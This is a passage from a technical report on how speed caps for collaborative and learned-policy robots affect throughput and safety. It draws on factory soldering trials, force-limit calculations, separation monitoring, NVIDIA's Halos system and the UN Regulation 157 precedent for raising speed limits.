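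At half speed, the best network's output is 46 per cent lower than at normal speed. The longer cycle accounts for 36 percentage points of that loss, and extra failures account for the rest.

These figures include the time spent on failed attempts but not the time spent clearing up after them. Somebody may have to remove a jammed parcel while the robot waits. If that takes c seconds, the average time per attempt is T + (1 − success rate) × c seconds. For the best network, the advantage of running at 1.5 times normal speed disappears once clearing up a failure takes about 15 seconds.

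In Kim and colleagues' study, workers needed about 47 seconds to repair a badly inserted cable. If a failed parcel stopped the robot for that long, the robot using the best network would complete 103 parcels an hour at half speed, 255 at normal speed, 208 at 1.5 times normal speed and 59 at double speed. Capping this robot at normal speed would then give it a higher output than letting it run at either of the faster speeds.

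Speeding up a robot can still raise its output if the time saved per attempt outweighs any extra failures. When Guo and colleagues sped up the kitchenware demonstrations, the diffusion policy's successes fell slightly, from 19 to 17 of 33 trials, but its average time fell from 61 to 39 seconds. If failures take as long as successes, the policy went from 34 completed tasks an hour to 47. The faster policy still completes more tasks per hour unless clearing up each failure takes more than about two and a half minutes. A cap that forced this robot back to its old pace would cut its output by more than a quarter.

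### A soldering robot on a factory floor

Kim and colleagues measured how a robot with learned controllers performed beside people on a live production line. They work for Neuromeka, the South Korean company that built the robot and owns the factory.

The two-armed robot worked without a fence around it. It picked up the cores of electric motors, inserted three cables into each and soldered them. Learned controllers handled the parts of the job that varied, and programmed motions did the rest. A neural network used data from a laser scanner to detect people and objects. The robot slowed to 70 per cent of its normal speed if the network detected something in a zone extending 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, and stopped if it detected something in the robot's active workspace.

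The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, or one every 172 seconds, excluding three stoppages for a solder jam and missing cables. Without safety slowdowns and stops, the average cycle was 159 seconds, so the slowdowns and stops added about 8 per cent to the time per motor.

The team also estimated the loss by recording the scanner data and the robot's motion during the production of 10 motors, then replaying the recording under different safety rules. The baseline was a robot that ignored people.

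| Safety rule | Increase in production time |
|---|---|
| Slow down in the outer zone, stop in the inner zone | 9% |
| Stop zone around each part of the arm that grows with its speed | 11% |
| Stop whenever anything comes within 20 cm of the table | 23% |

The 9 per cent estimate is close to the loss in the longer run, but a replay cannot capture changes in people's behaviour. For example, workers might keep further away from a robot that stopped whenever they approached, which would reduce the 23 per cent figure.

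The baseline also leaves out the time a fenced robot would lose to stops, since a worker usually has to stop it before going in to load parts. Workers visited this station about every 12 to 15 minutes. If each visit stopped a fenced robot for 40 seconds, it would lose about 5 per cent of its time, which would account for roughly half of the apparent loss from working without a fence.

The loss was also low because these visits were rare. If a worker had stayed in the outer zone all day, the robot would have run at 70 per cent speed throughout, and a motor could have taken up to 227 seconds. This is an upper limit because melting solder takes the same time however fast the arm moves.

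To meet the energy limit for contact with the face, the robot would have to run at about 43 per cent of normal speed instead of 70. The team calculated that the faster arm carried up to 0.295 joules in the slow-down zone, which is below the limits they used for the hand, arm and chest but well above the 0.11 joules for the face. They considered contact with the head unlikely because the robot works below average head height, though a worker who bends over the table could bring their head into range. At a constant 43 per cent, a motor could take up to 370 seconds.

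### Comparing the robot with the worker it assists

Three experienced workers averaged 141 seconds per motor at the same station, 18 seconds faster than the robot's uninterrupted cycle. Kim and colleagues note that Korean workers take a 10-minute break after every 50 minutes of work, and on that schedule a person makes about 21.3 motors an hour. The robot would make 22.6 without interruptions, but pauses cut its actual output to 20.9, slightly below the workers' rate.

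The robot was still useful because it freed the worker for other jobs. Before, one person ran a dipping machine, soldered the cables and tested the motors in turn, which took 319 seconds per motor. The team estimates that having the robot solder in parallel cuts this to between 160 and 176 seconds. This nearly doubles the output of that stage, but the team estimates that it raises the output of the whole manufacturing process by only about 5 per cent.

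These figures give an approximate minimum speed for the robot. At half speed, its cycle would take at most 318 seconds, almost the same as the old manual process. Below that speed, the factory could lose output by using the robot, but the worker would still have more time for other jobs. A factory may therefore be able to accept a lower cap than a comparison of cycle times suggests.

Slowing down for people also makes the robot's output harder to predict. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) calls safety-related downtime a major source of randomness in cycle times. A permanent cap may add more time on average than slowing down only for people, but it adds a similar amount to each cycle, so planners can schedule the next station around it.

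### How the limit for each kind of contact changes the loss

The loss in throughput depends heavily on which collision the engineer plans for. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) used a KUKA LBR iiwa collaborative arm in a mock pick-and-place task where a person periodically replaced an object. The arm moved at up to 1 m/s when nobody was near. The team chose a reduced speed of 0.42 m/s based on the limits for a blow to the chest.

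In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) applied the specification's formula to a hand trapped under the same model of arm and obtained a speed limit of only 0.16 m/s.

The next table shows how these speeds would affect a simple cycle in which the arm carries an object 60 cm, returns, and spends 2 seconds gripping and releasing. The calculation excludes the time to speed up and brake.

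| Basis for the speed | Speed | Cycle time | Cycles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody within reach | 1.0 m/s | 3.2 s | 1,125 |
| Blow to the chest | 0.42 m/s | 4.9 s | 741 |
| Trapped hand | 0.16 m/s | 9.5 s | 379 |

Limiting the arm's speed to protect a person's chest reduces output by 34 per cent, and limiting it to protect a trapped hand reduces output by 66 per cent. The arm can trap a hand against the table only near the end of a downward movement. If the lowest limit applied only to the last 10 cm of each approach, and the limit were 0.42 m/s everywhere else, the arm would complete about 640 cycles an hour. For a learned policy, the engineer would need to switch between these limits based on the arm's position, because the policy may descend somewhere unexpected.

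Measuring the forces can also recover some speed. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues drove the KUKA and a second arm, a UR10e, down onto a force sensor at different places and speeds, 934 times in all. The formula limited the UR10e to 0.13 m/s for a trapped hand. At a point 0.8 m from the base and 0.4 m above it, the arm could move at 0.16 m/s and stay within the same force limit. The UR10e also sprang back after each impact instead of continuing to press, so the team argued that the higher limit for brief contact could apply. That would allow 0.36 m/s, nearly three times the formula's figure.

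Closer to the base, however, the formula underestimated the force. At a point 52 cm out and 14 cm up, the team's fitted equation gives about 400 N at 0.2 m/s, while the formula predicts 212 N and even the higher limit is only 280 N. An engineer who measures forces to justify a faster robot may therefore find that it has to run more slowly in some places. The tests also covered only downward movements that ended in contact at the last joint, while a robot running a learned policy may hit someone from another direction.

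Unnecessary stops also reduce output. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, fitted a UR10e with a touch-sensitive skin. Their software estimated the force of each collision from the effective mass of the part that hit, and stopped the arm only if the force was too high. In a mock pick-and-place task, this was over 45 per cent more productive than using one fixed threshold for the whole arm, which means the fixed threshold lost about 31 per cent of the adaptive method's output. Both methods are ways of handling contact with people, so the results do not show the loss relative to a fenced robot.

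A slower arm may also need less floor space. In the 2019 KUKA experiment, a simple system that measured distance from the robot's base had to stop an arm moving at full speed when a person came within about 2 m. For an arm already slowed to 0.42 m/s, the distance was 1.4 m, which halves the area of the circle around the robot from about 12 to 6 square metres. A factory short of space might fit in a second slow robot and regain much of the lost output.

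### Slowness in a home

Households care more about whether a job gets done in time than about output per hour. Suppose a mobile robot clears 12 items from a table, carrying them one at a time to a kitchen 4 m away. It spends 40 seconds picking up and putting down each item, and travels 96 m in total. At 1 m/s, the job takes 9.6 minutes. With the base capped at 250 mm/s, it takes 14.4 minutes.

If the robot could carry four items at a time on a tray, the capped job would also take 9.6 minutes without a faster robot, although a loaded tray has its own hazards. Even without the tray, the extra five minutes hardly matter if everyone has gone to bed.

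The delay matters more when someone is waiting. To fetch an inhaler from 8 m away and bring it back, a robot travels for 64 seconds at 250 mm/s, compared with 16 seconds at 1 m/s. The delay can harm a person having an asthma attack, so a home robot with a low speed cap should not be the only way to get urgent medicine.

Timing a home robot's task is not enough to determine how much of its slowness comes from the speed cap. If a remote operator is controlling the robot, the time also depends on the operator's skill and the network delay. A useful test would record who was in control, how many attempts the robot made, how long it stood still and how often it ran at its speed limit. If the robot spent four minutes of a five-minute task standing still or retrying, doubling the cap would save at most 30 seconds of the remaining minute.

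### Indirect effects on safety

A slower robot takes longer to do the same work, which can expose people to it for longer. In a factory with fixed shifts, exposure may stay the same, because the robot runs for eight hours either way and produces less. But if the robot has to complete a fixed number of parcels, or the factory buys a second robot to make up the lost output, the total running time near people goes up.

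In the ParcelStow figures, the best ACT network takes 14.1 seconds per completed parcel at normal speed and 26.1 seconds at half speed, 85 per cent more. If dangerous lunges occur at a constant rate per hour, completing the same number of parcels at half speed produces roughly 85 per cent more lunges, each with half the peak force and a quarter of the energy. The lunges' total energy then falls by roughly 54 per cent, but the sum of their peak forces falls by only about 8 per cent.

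Neither total measures injury. If the cap brings every lunge below the level that causes injury, more lunges do little physical harm. But if a lunge can still injure someone at half speed, the longer running time cancels part of the benefit. This is a reason to base the cap on the force limits, since an arbitrary reduction in speed may still leave the robot fast enough to injure someone.

Safeguards that slow work can also give people a reason to weaken or bypass them. Kim and colleagues write that push-buttons and simple stop rules often interrupted work and reduced throughput. They first tried a simple detection rule, but replaced it with the neural network because the rule was too conservative and prone to false alarms. They state that this monitor is a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

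These engineers changed the safeguard openly and tested the result. A worker with a production target to meet might instead raise a limit or cover a scanner. Kim and colleagues' experience is evidence of the pressure, but they do not report any bypassing. It would still be sensible to protect the cap's setting with a key or password, and to fix needless stops before workers look for a way round them.

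If the cap makes a robot too slow to be worth buying, people also keep doing the work themselves. At Neuromeka's station, that would mean more hours with a hot soldering iron. The study does not compare the injury rates of doing this work and working beside the robot, so it doesn't show which is worse. Keeping the person may be safer for light work such as packing boxes, but when the job involves lifting heavy loads or handling toxic materials, a cap that prevents a bruise from the robot could leave a worker exposed to a much more serious injury.

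## Limits that change with the surroundings or with the evidence

A fixed speed limit has to be low enough for the most dangerous situation the robot will face, so it also slows the robot when nobody is near. Raising the limit when nobody is near, or after a long record of safe work, recovers some of the lost speed. Safety then depends on the speed monitor and also on either the sensor that detects people or the statistical argument that the record justifies a higher limit.

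### Zones and continuous scaling

Speed and separation monitoring limits a robot's speed according to its distance from the nearest person. The simplest version divides the floor into zones and uses a laser scanner to detect anything that crosses their boundaries. The controller slows the arm when something crosses the outer boundary and stops the arm when something crosses the inner one.

The protective separation distance from the earlier section determines where the lines go. The arm in that example starts braking after 0.1 seconds, brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 47 cm of separation at 0.25 m/s, so the inner line is 47 cm from the arm. The arm must have slowed to 0.25 m/s by the time a person reaches that line. Slowing from 1.0 m/s takes 0.25 seconds, including the delay. In that time the person walks 40 cm and the arm can travel 19 cm towards them, so the outer line has to be about 106 cm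 from the arm.

Continuous scaling has no lines. The controller measures the distance and calculates the highest speed at which the arm could still stop in time. With the same values, the required distance in metres is

S = 0.36 + 0.42 v + 0.1 v²

and the controller solves this for v. The table compares the two methods for an arm with a top speed of 1.0 m/s.

| Distance to the person | Zones | Continuous scaling |
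|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.25 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.87 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.51 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0 | 0.09 m/s |

Continuous scaling allows a higher speed than a zone system at almost every distance, but it requires an accurate position measurement, while a zone system only has to detect that something has crossed a line. If the sensor's position error were 20 cm larger, the permitted speed under continuous scaling would fall from 0.87 to 0.51 m/s at 0.8 m, and to 0.09 m/s at 0.6 m. Continuous scaling with a cheap depth camera can therefore lose most of its advantage over a zone system with a good scanner and two fixed lines.

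Neither method lets the arm move when a person is closer than 36 cm, which rules out most work at a shared bench. Engineers can avoid this restriction by combining either method with power and force limiting. The arm then follows the distance rule while people are further away, and when someone comes within reach, it slows to a speed at which contact is safe instead of stopping.

### Output compared with a fixed cap

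How much output a variable limit recovers depends mostly on how often people are near. In the pick-and-place cycle from the last section, the arm completes 1,125 cycles an hour at 1.0 m/s and 741 at 0.42 m/s, the speed based on a blow to the chest. If someone is within reach for 20 per cent of the time and the arm slows to 0.42 m/s only then, it averages about 1,050 cycles an hour, 41 per cent more than under a fixed cap at that speed. If someone is always within reach, the variable limit recovers no output.

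A robot that stops for people can get less work done than a slower one that keeps moving. With the same figures, an arm that runs at 1.0 m/s and stops whenever someone is within reach completes fewer cycles than the arm with the fixed cap if people are within reach more than 34 per cent of the time.

According to the figures in the last section, the soldering robot at Neuromeka's factory produced up to 32 per cent more motors with its slow and stop zones than it would have at a constant 70 per cent of normal speed. This comparison favours the variable limit because workers seldom came near the robot.

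A learned policy also has to keep working as the robot slows down and speeds up. A developer should test this before relying on a variable limit, by having someone repeatedly walk in and out of the slow zone.

### Knowing which part of the body is at risk

The distance to a person determines whether the robot could hit them. If the robot also had information about which body part it might hit and whether that part could recoil, it could move faster within reach of a person. Zanella and colleagues calculated how much slower a Panda arm must move when each piece of information is missing. In their reference case, three things are known: the robot's effective mass in the direction of the collision, the body region at risk, and the fact that nothing can trap that region. The percentages in the table are shares of the average speed permitted in that case, and "rough mass" means the simplified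 ISO estimate of effective mass, which ignores posture and direction.

| Body region | Everything known | Rough mass only | Clamping possible | Rough mass, face possible | Rough mass, face and clamping possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 1.55 m/s | 57% | 49% | 10% | 6% |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 m/s | 90% | 26% | 7% | 5% |
| Lower legs | 0.83 m/s | 56% | 49% | 18% | 12% |
| Face | 0.22 m/s | 70% | 85% | 70% | 46% |

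The speed limit for contact with the chest is 1.55 m/s, but a robot that cannot rule out hitting the face has to slow to 0.15 m/s, about 10 per cent of that speed. If it cannot rule out clamping either, the limit is 0.10 m/s, or about 6 per cent. Both figures include the loss from using the rough mass. Without the rough mass, the possibility of hitting the face would still cut the speed to 14 per cent, a far bigger loss than either the rough mass or the possibility of clamping causes alone.

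These figures are model calculations, and nobody ran a Panda at these speeds beside a person. The 1.55 m/s figure is an average over many postures and directions, so as a fixed limit it would be too fast in postures where the arm's effective mass is large. The hand figures imply a force limit about 40 per cent higher than that in the earlier collision table, so the percentages are more informative than the speeds.

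A fifteenfold increase in speed, from 0.10 m/s to 1.55 m/s, raises output only about fivefold, because the gripper needs 2 seconds per cycle at either speed. The pick-and-place cycle shortens from 14 seconds to 2.8 seconds. Counting the time to speed up and brake makes the gain somewhat smaller.

Most factories do not yet use limits of this kind. Zanella and colleagues attribute this partly to immature technology and partly to smaller firms' preference for simple, cheap installations. But engineers can raise the limit without a camera or person detector if a screen keeps heads, necks and legs out of the arm's reach, because they can then leave those regions out of the calculation. The trapped hand becomes the strictest case, and even with the rough mass its limit is about 0.31 m/s, roughly three times the 0.10 m/s limit.

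### When the sensors are wrong

A system that raises the speed limit when it detects nobody can wrongly raise it when it misses a person. Pagliarani and colleagues list several ways active safety can fail, including a lost view of the person, a wrong prediction of how the person will move, and delayed feedback.

Suppose a worker in dark clothes crouches in front of a dark cabinet to pick up a screw, and the detector detects only the cabinet. The arm keeps moving at 1.0 m/s. If it hits the worker's face, the collision model gives a peak force of about 430 N, more than six times the pain limit. Even an ordinary, correct movement can hit a person the system has missed, because the arm gets no signal to slow down.

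A detector also can't detect a person who is hidden from it, even if it works perfectly. Suppose a child steps out from behind a stack of boxes, 40 cm from the gripper, and walks towards it at 1 m/s. The system detects the child immediately, and the arm starts to brake 0.1 seconds later. If the arm was moving towards the child at 1.0 m/s, it is still moving at about 0.4 m/s when it hits the child. If it was moving at 250 mm/s, it stops with the child still 22 cm away.

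An engineer can avoid that collision by assuming a person is standing anywhere the sensors cannot see. With boxes 40 cm away, the continuous rule above would then limit the arm to 0.09 m/s. The robot becomes slow in a cluttered room even when nobody is there, which gives its owner a reason to tidy up or add sensors.

Late detection also removes the margin. Suppose an overloaded computer takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.1 to detect that a person has come within 88 cm of an arm moving at 1.0 m/s. If the two are moving towards each other, they meet after 0.34 seconds, before the arm has begun to brake. To cover the extra delay, the separation distance would have to grow from 88 to 166 cm.

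### Returning to the low limit

The usual defence is to make the low limit the default and allow the high limit only while the sensor system keeps confirming, several times a second, that the area is clear. If a confirmation is missing, late or doubtful, the safety-rated controller returns to the low limit, so a cut cable slows the robot instead of leaving it at high speed. This does not help with the worker in front of the cabinet, because in that case the system still reports with high confidence that the area is empty.

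Deciding what counts as doubtful is harder. Pagliarani and colleagues express safety as a margin, which for contact force is

ρ = 1 − F/F_max

A predicted force of 40 N on a face with a 65 N limit gives a margin of 0.38. Because the prediction may be wrong, one proposal is for the robot to use a low estimate of the margin, set so that the true margin should fall below it in no more than a chosen share of validation trials. The robot may proceed if this estimate is above zero, and otherwise it uses the fallback. If validation shows that the true margin can be 0.5 lower than predicted, the low estimate is −0.12 and the arm has to slow down, even though the predicted force was within the limit.

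The chosen share has to be small. At 5 per cent, a robot that passes close to people 100 times a day could have a smaller margin than it estimated on five of those passes. Pagliarani and colleagues also call for tests with noise, blocked views and conditions outside the training data, to check that the robot selects its fallback when it should and stops being cautious once the uncertainty has passed.

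The low limit must be safe without the sensors, since the robot uses it when they have failed. For a Panda that might trap somebody's head, that means 0.10 m/s. The high limit needs a ceiling too, in case the system fails to detect someone. An engineer might accept pain in that rare case but not a broken bone. With the values from the crash-test simulations, a Panda that traps someone's upper jaw reaches the fracture force at about 0.9 m/s. A fixed ceiling somewhat below that speed would keep the variable limit useful while making its failures less serious.

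### Nvidia's safety system

NVIDIA proposes adding cameras around the building because walls, loads, workers and vehicles can block the view from a robot's own cameras. The design is part of Halos for Robotics, a package of computers, safety software and inspection services that NVIDIA (2026) announced on 22 June.

Agility is the first company to adopt parts of the package. It is adding NVIDIA's computer module and operating software to the system that its humanoid, Digit, uses to detect people. The building cameras are a separate part of the package, and NVIDIA's main example of their use is a driverless forklift.

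According to NVIDIA, the camera system's software follows people and vehicles through the video streams and reports events, such as a worker entering the loading area. A second program combines the reports from several cameras and passes on only those that meet a confidence threshold. A third program decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off some of its onboard safeguards. The third program runs on a section of the chip with its own power and clock, isolated from the AI software. A separate monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data. If it finds a problem, the robot's onboard safeguards come back on.

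The confidence threshold cuts false alarms, but a faint view of a real person may also fall below it. The second program also discards late reports so that decisions rest on recent information. This is sensible for a late report that the area is clear, but discarding a late report that someone has walked in leaves the robot acting on the earlier, empty scene, unless the delay itself triggers the fallback. An integrator should test that case.

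Switching off onboard safeguards goes further than raising a speed limit. When the forklift is inside a trailer, its own sensors wrongly register the walls and cargo as obstacles, and it slows to a crawl or stops. If the building cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system mutes those sensors. Suppose the cameras and the onboard sensors each miss one person in 1,000, independently. Together they would miss one person in a million, but with the onboard sensors muted, the system would miss one in 1,000. Muting them therefore trades some safety for productivity, although NVIDIA writes that "Safety and productivity are no longer in tension".

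The company's claims also go beyond what outside assessors had confirmed by the launch. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation, had inspected the safety concept for the forklift. It was still inspecting the computer module, the operating software and the sensor link for "certification readiness". TÜV SÜD, another German organisation, had inspected the chip and the core software under ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles. Digit did not yet have its final certification. Quartz (2026) reported that the two companies would first put it through NVIDIA's own but externally accredited inspection laboratory.

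NVIDIA describes the isolated section of the chip as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest level in a general standard for safety electronics. That rating covers hardware faults and the hardware's development process, but not how often the camera software misses a crouching worker. To set a separation distance, an integrator needs both the rate of missed people and the delay between a camera image and a stop signal, and NVIDIA's technical description gives neither. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* page refers readers to the current certification documents for the exact configuration and scope.

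The camera software is also unfinished. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.2.1 warn that some features are at an alpha stage and unsuitable for production, and the notes for version 1.3 repeat the alpha warning. The fallback depends on a monitor for blocked cameras and unfamiliar images, which was introduced as a preview in version 1.2. Version 1.3 also adds a lockout for faults in the decision program. NVIDIA tests the whole chain with simulated workers, forklifts and camera images, which can reveal errors in the logic but not how often the cameras would miss people in real use.

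Amit Goel, who runs NVIDIA's robotics partnerships, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the article that Mint republished, that a robot's safety brain and functional brain "need to talk to each other often and with much higher context". An abrupt stop might make a humanoid fall, and more context could help it choose a better response. But to keep the two brains independent, information from the policy should be able to lower the speed limit but not raise it, unless a separate sensor confirms that the higher speed is safe.

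### Raising a cap as evidence accumulates

A developer can also start with a low cap and raise it once the robot has worked safely for long enough. The statistics are those of the rule of three. If dangerous events occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5 per cent gives

λ = 3.0/T

After 3,000 hours without an event, the developer can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a robot that runs for 4,000 hours a year could still have four events a year. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 hours takes 30,000 event-free hours. If one event occurs during the test, the 3.0 in the formula rises to 4.7, and the developer needs about 4,700 hours to support the claim of one per 1,000 hours.

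Hours at low speed are weak evidence of safety at high speed, particularly if the developer counts only injuries or contacts. Suppose an arm capped at 250 mm/s lunges 30 times in 3,000 hours, each time towards a hand between 5 and 30 cm away. The automatic stop needs only 3 cm, so the developer records no contacts and could infer a rate below one per 1,000 hours. At 1.0 m/s the stop needs 20 cm. If the distances are evenly spread, the same 30 lunges would cause 18 collisions, or one every 167 hours.

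The developer should count wrong movements, including those that harmed nobody. Pagliarani and colleagues make the related point that one unexplained lunge may affect trust more than many normal trials. Recording each command before the cap reduces it also helps, because the log then shows the speed the policy commanded. But developers cannot fully predict from the log what would happen without the cap, because a faster arm would have met different situations.

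The rate of wrong movements can change with speed, as the success rates in ParcelStow did. People who are used to a slow arm may also stand too close when it speeds up.

The developer can learn more by collecting evidence at the higher speed before anyone is exposed to it. The robot can run at the proposed speed behind a fence, with dummies at the bench so that the camera images still contain human shapes. After that, the developer can raise the cap in small steps. Each of four steps from 250 mm/s to 1.0 m/s would multiply the speed by about 1.4 and double the energy. If each step requires 3,000 hours of prior operation across all the robots, ten robots that each run for 4,000 hours a year would complete the four steps in three to four months.

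Ten robots in one warehouse accumulate operating hours quickly, but always with the same boxes, lighting and staff. Three thousand hours from ten different sites would be better evidence than three thousand from one. The count of hours also has to restart, at least in part, when the developer retrains the policy, fits a different gripper or moves the robot to a new kind of workplace. One serious lunge is enough reason to lower the speed limit, which should take much less evidence than raising it.

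### How the limit for self-driving cars rose

UN Regulation 157 set a speed cap that regulators later raised. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself within its lane and the driver must be ready to take over when asked. Governments adopted it in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021 with a top speed of 60 km/h. The system could operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice, the speed and road limits together confined it to traffic jams on motorways.

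In June 2022 governments adopted an amendment that allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h for passenger cars and light vans, and permitted automatic lane changes. It took effect in January 2023.

The timing suggests that the cap was not raised because safe hours had accumulated. Mercedes-Benz, the first manufacturer approved under the regulation, had begun selling its system in Germany only in May 2022, a month before the vote. Honda had leased about 100 cars with a similar system in Japan since the previous year. If each Honda had driven itself for 100 hours without a serious event, the rule of three would have put the rate of serious events below about one per 3,300 hours, which is much too weak a result to justify motorway speeds.

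The higher limit came with stricter technical requirements. At 60 km/h, a car's sensors must detect objects at least 46 m ahead, and the amendment requires a longer range for a higher top speed because a faster car takes longer to stop. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 36 m to stop from 60 km/h and 148 m from 130 km/h. The amendment did not make any existing car faster, because a manufacturer has to show that its own system meets the requirements for the speed it declares.

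Mercedes took a smaller step in December 2024, when the German authority approved a version of its system for up to 95 km/h in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle. The useful precedent for robots is that each speed had its own conditions and its own test of the sensors. The regulation's history does not show that hours of safe operation at low speed justify a higher cap.

A fallback meant to be cautious can do harm if it relies on a faulty reading of the scene. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception system had misclassified the situation, so the car began to pull over when it should have stayed still. Dropping to a low speed is a safer fallback for a fixed arm, since it requires no new judgement about what is happening.

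### What each kind of limit depends on

Each method of raising the limit requires something more to be right, beyond a working speed monitor and a correct setting. The table lists these additional requirements.

| Limit | What else has to be right | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed low cap | The force limits and the robot's mass in the worst posture | A harder blow than planned |
| Zones | Detection of everyone who crosses a line, the assumed walking speed and the delay | Full speed beside a person |
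| Continuous scaling | The same, and the measured distance | Braking that starts too late |
| Limit for each body part | The body part, its freedom to recoil and the arm's posture | Up to seven times the permitted force, if the arm hits a face at the average chest speed |
| Cap raised on evidence | A complete record, and a policy, task and workplace that stay the same | A dangerous event rate higher than the record suggests |

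A fixed cap depends on things that hardly change from one hour to the next, so an engineer can check them once and repeat the check after a modification. A person detector, however, has to work with new clothing, lighting and clutter every day. If people approach a robot four times an hour and the detector misses one approach in 10,000, it misses someone every 2,500 hours on average. That is far more often than a safety-rated speed monitor fails, although most of the people missed won't be harmed because the arm will be elsewhere.

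Letting a robot speed up when its detector finds no one nearby is easiest to justify in a warehouse aisle that people enter a few times a day. The robot can run fast for hours between the approaches that the detector has to catch. At a packing bench, where a person's hands are always within reach, the detector has to be right all day, and the robot could seldom speed up.
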